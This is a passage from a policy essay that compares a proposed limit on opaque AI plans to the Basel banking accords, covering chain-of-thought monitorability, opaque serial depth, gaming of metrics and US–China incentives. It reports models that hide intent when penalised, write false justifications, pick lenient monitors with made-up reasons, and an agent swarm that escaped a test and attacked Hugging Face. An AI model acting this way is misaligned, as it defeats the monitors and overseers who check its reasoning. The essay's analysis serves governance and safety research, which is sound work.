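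Scores of this kind can also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when testers told it to alter its chain of thought. OpenAI found this encouraging, since a model that cannot control its chain of thought cannot easily disguise its reasoning. Six months later, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported success rates on chains of moderate length of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The March figure covers a different length of text, so only the last three are comparable. This ability is an indirect sign of risk, and according to Inc. Russia's account of a later OpenAI study, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some trials. Still, a regulator who had set a limit in March on the assumption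 that models lacked this control would have needed to revise it by September.

These tests don't measure whether people understand a plan. The grid system could honestly write down every step of its reasoning, and the engineer could still be unable to judge the four thousand changes. He could also judge the contract with the gas plants without reading any of the system's reasoning. Monitorability helps reviewers, mainly by exposing bad intentions, but a legibility limit would also need the prediction and planted-error tests.

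### A measure that works before training

The measure most like a leverage ratio is opaque serial depth, the longest series of computing steps that a model can perform without passing through readable text. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed it, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from a nonprofit AI safety group, gives a detailed version. For a standard model the depth is roughly

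layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Layers are the successive stages of the model's calculation, width is how many numbers represent each piece of text within a layer, and text length is the number of pieces (tokens) the model can take in. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. If the developer loops the model, sending information through all the layers twice before it writes anything, the depth doubles to 10,320. If the model takes 1,000 steps of unwritten reasoning, the depth exceeds 5 million. According to Redwood Research, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

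Anyone who knows a model's design can calculate its depth before the developer pays for training. Depth is a crude measure, like a leverage ratio. Training can make a model's text unreadable without changing its depth, and Redwood Research admits that one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores too high because of a flaw in the definition.

Two reasonable measures can give very different results, as they did for Astra. Its design includes some looping, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said its depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra had 8.6 times better odds than the next best model of completing a reasoning task without writing out its reasoning. If the next best model managed 20% of such tasks, Astra would manage about 68%. Both claims can be true, because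 more capable models need to write out less of their reasoning even when their depth is similar. Even a factor of two could be a large difference, since Redwood Research regards a doubling of depth as equivalent to years of ordinary growth.

Outsiders would also need a way to verify what developers report. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have independent evaluators report on every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. It suggests reviewing the evidence on monitorability about every six months. Evaluators would not have to see the designs if they could interview employees and receive tips from whistleblowers.

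How useful interviews are depends on what employees may say. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes an agreement that gives staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR "employee-like access" to Anthropic but excludes model architectures, which are needed to calculate depth. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, who had been in contact with outside evaluators. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. Whoever is right, interviews are less useful as evidence when employees are unsure what they may tell an outsider.

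A limit could instead depend on what monitors can catch, whatever the model's design. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online post about reasoning in a form that humans can't read, proposes that developers deploy a model internally only if it fails to get sophisticated sabotage past a monitor. The monitor may use any technique, so a developer could keep an unreadable design if it had another way to inspect it. This seems fairer than a limit on depth, but testers can apply it only to a trained model, when the developer has already paid for it. It also wouldn't cover the grid plan, which is opaque but isn't sabotage.

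### What legibility costs

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives an early measurement of how much capability models lose when they are trained to be easier to check. The models were trained to solve school mathematics problems. Training only for correct answers produced solutions that people found harder to check. Training a model to write solutions that a weaker model could verify made them easier to check, but the model got fewer answers right than one trained only for correctness. School mathematics is very different from planning for a power grid, so the size of that loss is mainly of historical interest.

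In the more recent *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, Kahn (2026) refers to studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. On those figures, a developer that gave up looping would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. Kahn gives no figure for Astra. OpenAI says it limited the looping in that model to keep the reasoning legible.

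Developers can also make plans more legible by spending more on computing and letting a model write more. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. The operator of a national grid would hardly notice if a readable plan cost $3,000 to compute and an opaque one $1,000, but a company that answers millions of small requests a day would notice if its computing bill tripled.

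Capability and monitorability do not seem to trade off at a fixed rate. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak relationship between them, and its direction varied by model and subject. In one small model, training on instruction-following made the reasoning highly monitorable but substantially reduced performance.

All these figures describe how a model reasons. To measure how much capability a legibility limit sacrifices, assessors would have to ask for both the best plan and the best legible plan, and try both. A developer that wanted a looser limit would have little reason to work hard on the legible plan. Some banks may have inflated their early estimates of what Basel III would cost them, and developers' estimates would deserve the same suspicion.

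### Mehta's design

The closest existing proposal to a Basel accord for AI is by Pranav Mehta of MATS Research in Berkeley. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, covers the models that developers use internally, because the most capable versions appear there first. A government clearinghouse would receive reports of dangerous findings and pass them to expert groups with prepared responses. Separately, three metrics would determine how much testing, auditing and restriction a model needs:

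- Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much harm a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach. With 100 units of computing power, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, the score is 40.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model fail. Each hour has a weight for the tester's independence and another for access, from 1.0 for full access to the model's internals down to 0.2 for use from outside.
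- The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model keeps to its safety rules under hostile prompts and on long tasks.

A high score on the first metric or a low score on either of the others would bring stricter requirements. None of the three measures legibility, so a legibility limit would need another metric. Experts could test a model for thousands of hours and find it perfectly consistent, and it could still produce a plan that nobody can follow.

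The autonomy factor and the testing weights would also need work. The autonomy factor is relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so if a rival released one twice as autonomous, the model in the example would drop from 40 to 20 without becoming any safer. The testing weights, which Mehta calls placeholders, could favour a developer's own staff. If in-house testers have full access and an independence weight of 0.5, 100 hours of their testing count as 50, while 100 hours from fully independent testers with only outside access count as 20. This would at least give developers a reason to offer outsiders better access.

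Mehta also adapts six mechanisms from banking. The last column of the table below is an inference about how each might apply to opaque plans and is not part of Mehta's proposal.

| Banking mechanism | Mehta's counterpart | Possible use for opaque plans |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | More testing and auditing for riskier models | More checking for plans with higher opacity weights |
| Extra capital for the most important banks | Strictest rules for the most important AI developers | A lower cap for developers whose systems run essential services |
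| Buffers that rise in a credit boom | Controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly | A cap that shrinks when reviewers are falling behind |
| Public disclosure | Published safety results and incident counts | Published opacity-weighted actions |
| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | A tested way to reverse each opaque plan |
| Technical expertise at central banks | A government unit with AI experts | Assessors who can run the tests themselves |

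Mehta expects developers to game the metrics and proposes several defences. Any trained evaluator could use standard tables to score autonomy and reach. Developers would publish their own score beside the standard one, and outside auditors could check both, with penalties for serious misreporting. Requirements would mostly be based on averages over a period, so a developer would gain little by improving its score for a single day.

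Basel's output floor sets a minimum for modelled risk-weighted assets, at 72.5% of the standardised figure, but the proposal describes it as a cap. The difference matters to anyone copying the rule. If the standardised figure is 100, a cap would let a bank with optimistic models report 55 and force a bank with cautious models to cut its figure from 90 to 72.5.

Mehta acknowledges four limits to the comparison with banking. AI capability has no balance sheet for auditors to check. Lenders continually reprice the risk of dealing with a bank, but no market does this for AI developers. Capabilities change within weeks or months, while credit cycles last years, so supervisors have less time to react. And no equivalent of a lender of last resort can limit the damage once a dangerous system has spread. Mehta also accepts that metrics built on estimates could give false assurance, and proposes calibrating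 them in pilot exercises. The paper has no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that any of the metrics predicts harm.

A legibility limit has nothing like a bank's balance sheet to check reviewers' judgments against, which is probably the most serious of these gaps. Researchers compared German banks' risk estimates with recorded defaults and found that the banks had understated risk. No comparable event occurs when a reviewer wrongly believes he understands a plan. The plan may work anyway, or it may fail and people may blame something else, such as the weather. Planting errors in plans fills part of the gap, because assessors then know what reviewers should find.

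Another option is to regulate something easier to count. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for computing power, with fewer permits required from developers that show stronger safeguards. He recognises that developers might split their work to stay below the thresholds. Permits could also encourage opacity. If looped designs save computing power in training, developers that use them will need fewer permits, unless the adjustment for safeguards offsets the saving.

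### How developers could game the limit

No developer has yet faced a legibility limit, so the table below is inferred from what banks did.

| What banks did | What a developer could do | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed 364-day credit lines to stay under a one-year boundary | Split an opaque plan into legible pieces | Judge all actions from one planning run together |
| Moved assets to conduits or trading accounts | Relabel the plan as advice or routine maintenance | Weight plans by their effects, whatever their label |
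| Relied on risk estimates by their own staff | Choose lenient reviewers | Assign reviewers at random and test them with planted errors |
| Left unfavourable facts out of a risk model | Supply a readable rationale that did not guide the plan | Change a fact in the rationale and see whether the plan changes |

The obvious way around the limit in the grid operator's case is to split the four thousand changes into forty batches of a hundred. An engineer might understand and approve every batch but be unable to judge their combined effect. The Basel accord dealt with a similar problem by applying the capital ratio to whole banking groups. The equivalent would be to treat batches as one plan if the system produced them in the same run or tested them in the same simulation. A determined developer could use separate runs, so assessors would also have to check whether the batches depend on one another.

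If the rule covers only what an AI system does by itself, a developer can evade it by relabelling the system's decisions as recommendations and having an employee approve them. If the employee approves 998 of 1,000 recommendations after a few seconds each, the system is making the decisions. Approval rates and times are easy to record, so a regulator could count such recommendations as the system's own actions. The developer could then tell employees to wait longer and reject a few more, so checking whether employees catch planted errors would again be a better test.

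There is some evidence on how reviewers are chosen, but it concerns AI models, not the companies that make them. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that could report their own misbehaviour to AI or human monitors. The models reported about 16% of the cases they should have, and none of the most serious ones. When they did report, they chose the least strict monitor and gave made-up reasons for the choice. A developer that let its systems choose their own reviewers might therefore get lenient ones without asking for them.

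Because people cannot read everything, many reviewers would probably be AI models too, perhaps from the same developer as the models they review. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so these percentages cannot be treated as general rates. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. It also said its evaluations were less effective because OpenAI had, for a time, asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models.

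The test is also relevant to misleading rationales, because the reviewer became less accurate when given more explanation. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment of April 2025 in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications. Zaman and Srivastava have since argued that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The low percentages therefore overstate how often the text misleads, but this argument accounts less well for the false justifications.

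A legibility limit could make this worse. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and taught it to hide its intent. A developer that trained its systems to write rationales that reviewers would approve might get persuasive rationales with little connection to the plans. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, just as German banks' estimates could become too low without anyone tampering with a model.

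The best defence is to check whether the rationale influenced the plan. If the system recommends keeping two gas plants on standby because it forecasts high demand in January, assessors can lower the forecast and run the system again. If it still recommends the plants, the forecast was not the real reason. Korbak and colleagues suggested a similar check, altering the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Assessors can test only some of the facts in a long rationale, so they should choose them without telling the developer.

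### A floor under the developer's own count

Despite these defences, a developer would have many chances to judge its own plans generously. An output floor would limit how much it could gain by doing so. Suppose its systems carry out 1,000 plans of equal size in a month. Its own reviewers find 100 of them opaque, so it reports 100 opacity-weighted actions. An outside body applies a standard test to the same plans and gets 400. If regulators borrow Basel's 72.5% floor, the developer must count at least 72.5% of the outside body's figure, or 290.

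With a cap of 200, the developer would comply by its own count of 100 but break the limit under the floor, which would raise the count to 290, or 72.5% of the standard test's 400. It would have to change its plans until the standard test gave no more than 275. If the rule instead required an hour of independent checking for each opacity-weighted action, the floor would raise the requirement from 100 hours to 290. In either case, the developer would gain nothing by persuading its own reviewers to report 50 instead of 100. It would still benefit from a favourable count, since 290 is well below 400. There is also no AI-specific reason to set the floor at 72.5%.

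The floor fails when the standard test is wrong. Suppose that 800 of the plans are opaque and the test detects only half of them. The developer then counts only 290, little more than a third of the true figure. If the test misses the same plans as the developer's reviewers and also gives 100, the floor is 72.5 and has no effect. The test can also overcount. If only 100 plans are opaque and the test gives 400, the developer has to give up useful plans or pay for unnecessary checking, even though its own count was correct.

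Publishing a good test may make it less reliable. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes a company statement that mentions open-sourcing its monitorability tests. Outsiders can repeat published tests, but any developer can also train its models to do well on them. Regulators could keep some planted errors secret and replace them often. They could also add a different kind of limit, such as one on serial depth, so that a developer would have to get round both. The Basel Committee similarly uses a leverage ratio alongside its risk weights. But a limit on depth constrains only how much a model can reason without writing, so it would not catch a plan that the system explains in full and reviewers wrongly believe they understand.

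## Whether AI rivals have the incentives that produced the 1988 agreement

Even if assessors could measure opaque plans well, rivals would have to agree on a limit. The 1988 agreement followed a debt crisis that led Congress to intervene in banking regulation. American banks faced stricter rules at home and wanted foreign rivals to face them too, and Japanese banks needed access to New York and London. A few regulators who already knew one another bargained over a cost that could be spread over years, and they made a concession to Japan, which stood to lose most. As of December 2026, several of these conditions hold among American AI developers, but few hold between the United States and China.

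### What companies and governments proposed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy so that it would pause development over inadequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A bank that fears being the only one to obey a stricter rule reasons the same way. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development.

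Also in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the head of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that gave two reasons to slow down, this attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

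*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI was among the first to agree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were no new laws, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report.

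On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for a US law, and OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal. The table sorts the year's proposals by whether they concern legibility.

| Proposal or agreement | What it covers | Legibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | When the company would pause | No, safety and pace |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for slowing automated AI development | No, pace |
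| Amodei's September essay | Evaluators and coordinated limits on progress | No, safety and pace |
| White House accord | Voluntary self-policing | No, safety |
| US–China dialogue | Testing practices, incident alerts, human judgment | Not directly |
| Amodei's November essay | Legal duties, waiting periods, capability thresholds | No, safety and pace |
| OpenAI's November proposal | How far AI may surpass people | Partly |

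Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman came closest to the idea of a legibility limit. They warned that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", and proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. These limits would restrict capability, which is only loosely related to opacity. A system not much smarter than the grid engineer could still propose four thousand changes that he cannot judge, and a far smarter one might recommend something he can judge, such as the contract with the gas plants.

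*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposed treaties and found that most would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Some researchers would add the size of the model, its training data or its estimated capabilities. Computing power is easier to measure than opacity, and none of the thresholds in the review depends on whether people can follow a system's reasoning. The review does mention a model's architecture, which other researchers had considered hard to quantify, though opaque serial depth now measures one part of it.

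The proposals that do mention legible reasoning come from researchers and online writers. Redwood Research wants independent evaluators to track how new designs affect monitorability, and the post on banning "neuralese" proposes allowing a model's internal use only if monitors can catch its sabotage. Neither idea appears in the plans that company leaders and governments discussed in the autumn.

### The shock

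The debt crisis of 1982 threatened American banks with losses that anyone could calculate from their accounts. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He bases his case on a forecast that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That can persuade people who work with the technology, but a government can more easily delay acting on a forecast than on a loss that has already occurred.

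Congress also had leverage over the banks in 1983 because their rescue depended on American money for the IMF. It does not have that leverage over AI developers now, because they raise their money from investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

A second warning came on 30 November, when Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. This danger is more widely shared than that of the Hugging Face attack, because a weakness in an encryption standard affects everyone who relies on it, whatever their country.

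These incidents have brought the companies closer to accepting limits, but they provide little support for a limit on opaque plans. At Hugging Face, the agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned them. No reviewer had approved a plan they could not understand, so the attack is a better argument for containing and testing AI systems. An incident in which competent people approved a plan and could not later explain why it failed would come closer to making the case for limiting opaque plans, as the debt crisis did for capital rules.

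### Rules at home

American bank regulators looked for foreign partners because their own banks objected to facing a stricter rule alone. American AI developers now want rules that bind their competitors, and some have asked for them more openly than the banks ever did. Amodei's November proposals would require companies to:

- assess risks whenever they start training a leading model or using it internally, and report serious incidents
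- submit to government or licensed testers, with regulators able to block training, release or internal use
- give embedded evaluators access like an employee's
- wait 60 to 90 days at first before using a much more capable model to help build its successors
- stop at certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei would have an expert agency set the thresholds and suggests no values himself. His proposals would apply only to companies developing the most advanced models.

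Nobody can yet count on such a law. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. Exempting smaller companies answers part of this complaint, but it leaves uncovered small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks is also right that the large developers have something to gain. The American banks that wanted Japan bound by capital rules in 1987 had something to gain too, and the resulting rule still raised capital at weak banks. A company's self-interest is a reason to check a rule's design, but it may also get the rule adopted.

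Developers also face pressure for much stricter laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". If developers come to believe a ban is possible, they may work harder for a milder rule, just as Japanese bankers raised capital early when officials warned them that the terms might be severe.

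Even a strict American law might not make American developers seek one that also binds China, because the United States can slow Chinese developers by withholding chips. In 1987 the Federal Reserve could not stop Japanese banks from raising cheap money at home, so it had to bring them under the same rule as American banks. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chips. American developers can hope for protection from Chinese competition without an agreement, which removes much of the motive that led American bank regulators to negotiate abroad.

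### Chips in place of bank licences

The United States has advanced chips that China needs, just as it had something Japan needed in 1987. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy is the H200, a second-tier product (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department also acted against Chinese companies that rent American chips in overseas data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States.

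But the United States does not offer China better chips in return for safer AI. The invented payoffs used earlier for Japan show the difference this makes. If the United States keeps a strict limit, its rival gets 3 by adopting the limit and 4 by staying lax. Suppose losing access to chips lowers China's payoff by 2.

| American policy on chips | China adopts the limit | China stays lax |
|---|---|---|
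| Sell in either case | 3 | 4 |
| Withhold in either case | 1 | 2 |
| Withhold only if China stays lax | 3 | 2 |

Withholding chips from China whether or not it adopts the limit makes it worse off, but it would still do better without the limit. Only an offer of chips conditional on adopting the limit gives it a reason to do so. In 1987 a Japanese bank could keep its access to New York and London by meeting the capital standard, but a Chinese developer cannot get advanced chips by making its AI plans legible. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, but he tied the sale to the chips' age, not to anything China does.

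The conditional policy would also get weaker over time. It works in the example because losing American chips lowers China's payoff by 2, which is more than the 1 it gains by staying lax. If Chinese chips improved until losing American ones lowered its payoff by only 0.5, China would get 3.5 from staying lax. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", although an official defending export controls has reason to say so. He also noted that China has ordered few H200s while it develops its own chips.

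A host country can close a foreign bank's branch if the bank stops meeting the standard, but an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold. Rented computing power is more like a branch, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. Offering it in exchange for a legibility limit would therefore work better than offering chips, but the November rule restricts such rentals.

China can retaliate. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Its Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. American officials disagree about how hard to press China. Bessent complained of delays at the Commerce Department, and when reporters asked Trump about the split before the November summit,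 he said he did not want to insult China just before arriving. The Federal Reserve's threat in 1987 was more believable because an act of Congress backed it.

Governments could instead close their markets to AI services from developers that break the limit. This would be closer to what happened in 1987 and could hurt a developer that depends on foreign customers. It would be less effective against downloadable models, which need no local branch, and would not directly restrict opaque plans that a developer or a state carries out at home.

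### Few parties, but not allies

Twelve countries agreed to the first accord, and three of them settled its hardest question. AI development is at least as concentrated. A handful of American companies and their Chinese competitors build the most capable models, and Scholefield and colleagues note that the chips come from a few suppliers, which makes large training runs easier to detect. A limit for the leading developers would need few signatures. But less capable systems can also produce plans that people can't follow, and many more companies and public bodies will run those systems.

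The twelve countries behind the 1988 agreement were also on good terms politically. Nine belonged to NATO, Japan relied on American military protection, and Sweden and Switzerland were neutral. A Japanese supervisor who showed his banks' accounts to the Federal Reserve gave away commercial information at most. If China let American assessors sample its AI plans, the assessors might learn about weapons, cyber operations or industrial policy. Each government would want to exempt its military plans, where an opaque plan could do the most harm.

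Trump and Xi have agreed on one principle that bears on military plans. Bessent said after their meeting on 19 November that people should always be involved when AI is used in military decisions, and that no major operation should start without a human being. This is probably the nearest the two states have come to a legibility limit, but it does not require the person who decides to understand the plan. An officer could satisfy it by approving an AI system's battle plan in a few seconds, without being able to say why the plan should work. Bessent did not describe any way for either side to check the other's compliance.

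Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a wider pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. A pact that defined control as the ability to judge a plan would amount to a legibility limit. Without that definition, the pact would have the same gap as the military principle.

### Working relations among regulators

The Basel Committee had existed for almost fourteen years when it published the accord, and its members had done most of the technical work before British and American regulators agreed on a standard.

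Officials in countries allied with the United States have begun similar work. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had AI safety institutes or similar bodies by early 2025. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes an agreement between the American and British institutes to cooperate on research, standards and testing. The two governments would therefore have staff who could draft an AI agreement like their January 1987 deal, if they ever wanted one.

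The American and Chinese governments have much less to build on. In September they set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI risks, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". After the November summit it was still unclear what the incident channel would cover or how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

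EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at that summit Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology. These public positions are the reverse of those in 1987, when the United States pushed for a common rule and the other side held back. But China can easily make this request, because a rule that slows everyone would slow the leader most.

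Regulators could start on the technical work before governments agree on a limit. They could give the same forty plans to reviewers in several countries, plant errors in half of them and compare the results. The Basel Committee's early comparisons of capital were not binding, but they made the quick deal of 1987 possible. Voluntary standards among companies could serve a similar purpose by training assessors and setting an agenda. This preparation takes years, so an accord on the Basel model is unlikely to slow AI development soon.

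Embedded evaluators are the most developed part of this groundwork, and Amodei cites supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have a legal right to see a bank's books.

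### Time to adjust, and the price of agreement

Banks had more than four years to reach the 8% capital minimum, and most were already close to it or above it. AI developers would want a transition too, but their systems would change greatly over four years. If Amodei is right that six to twelve months separate a harmless swarm from a disastrous one, a transition as long as Basel's would end long after a disastrous swarm became possible.

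A legibility limit could still be easy to adopt at first, for a different reason. If reviewers can follow most of the plans that developers act on today, the limit would initially rule out very few. It would rule out more later, as systems produced better plans that nobody could judge, and by then backing out might be harder. The early years of Basel I were similar. But an easy start would not show whether developers will keep to the limit once it requires them to give up useful plans, and every new design that makes reasoning harder to read increases what they would have to give up at the start.

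Companies have so far given up little voluntarily. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security. Smaller research continued, and UA.News reports that the company may extend the delay. Anthropic also promised not to use a new leading model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this waiting period wholly inadequate. Assuming that six more generations of Claude remain before the critical point, he calculates that the waits would total twelve weeks, during which the company could continue its research with older models.

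These steps are nonetheless some evidence that a developer may act alone. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after listing on the stock market, with no assurance that OpenAI would do the same. However, it acted alone only where it had little to lose, which fits the February policy, and it describes the measures as experiments that it may drop. According to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, companies could in theory slow down at any time, but competition, profit and Trump's opposition hinder a joint slowdown.

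Japan's concession in 1987 was permission to count 45% of its banks' unrealised gains. An AI agreement might have to satisfy two different losers:

- **Developers with hard-to-read designs.** OpenAI would probably lose most under a limit on opaque serial depth, since it has already built looping into Astra. It might accept a rule that allowed looped models as long as outside monitors could catch their sabotage. That would keep the design in use and leave the public dependent on the quality of the monitors.
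- **The state that is behind.** A limit on the pace of development would tend to preserve the American lead, which gives China a reason to refuse. A legibility limit is easier for a follower to accept, because it can still catch up in everything that people understand. China would probably also ask for chips, and this is the concession that Amodei's plan and current American policy rule out.

Concessions that make a rule acceptable can also weaken it. The 1988 agreement let Japanese banks count shares they held toward their capital, but those shares lost value when the banks most needed capital. In an agreement between the United States and China, the most likely concession would be an exemption for national security, which could cover the plans that each side most fears from the other.

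### Basel or the anti-money-laundering body

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. She points out in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) that states built nuclear weapons in identifiable facilities, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Her model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rather than the Basel Committee. FATF sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. She chaired its risk group, so she knows the system well and has some stake in its reputation.

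Like the Basel Committee, FATF has no power to make law and relies on reviews by experts from other countries. When the Basel Committee graded the EU materially non-compliant in 2014, it published the grade and left other governments to decide whether to respond. FATF, by contrast, puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public list. Countries on its "grey list" agree to a plan of reforms and report on their progress. FATF calls on all governments to make their banks apply extra checks to any business with countries on its "black list" and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. Foreign banks then charge more for such business or refuse it, so a listed country loses money until it reforms.

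FATF's assessors also judge whether a country's rules work in practice, whereas the Basel reviews cover only the written rules. If the Committee had had FATF's powers in 2014, it might have asked other supervisors to make their banks hold more capital against derivatives with EU banks until the EU changed its law.

Wagman proposes shared principles, criteria based on real-world results, and panels from government and industry to judge whether companies and states meet them. Those that comply would get trust and market access, and the others would face rising costs. The scheme would add the conditional penalty that American chip policy lacks. It could also work well on smaller countries that might otherwise host developers trying to escape a limit.

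The threat of a FATF-style listing is less likely to work on the countries that matter most. FATF has never listed the United States or China, and its threat depends on banks in New York and other large centres, which cannot easily cut off their own country. Wagman accepts that an understanding between the two powers would be essential, and argues that a wider coalition such as the G20 would then make it last. Countries also have less motive to accept a legibility limit, because it would ask them to give up something useful for building capable AI, which every government wants, whereas FATF asks them to stop things most of them consider harmful, such as terrorist financing.

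Judging countries by results is also a problem when plans are opaque, because a plan nobody understood can work for years before it fails. Assessors would have to rely on tests of reviewers, as under a Basel-style rule. Microsoft, which develops AI itself, recommends asking which functions of existing bodies carry over instead of which body is the best analogy. Under that approach, an AI agreement could take its common measure from Basel and its listing from FATF.

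### If the winner keeps the lead for good

A bank that loses customers can win them back, and the Japanese banks that dominated world lending in 1987 had lost their position within a decade. An AI lead may be permanent. If a system can build its own successor, a small lead could quickly grow too large for any rival to overcome, and the state that held it might control the others. No bank regulator had to decide whether to give up a chance at such power. A government that believed this power was possible would not give up its chance in return for access to chips, and it would fear that a rival was secretly pursuing the same power.

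Governments and companies do reason this way. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Bessent says American developers need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

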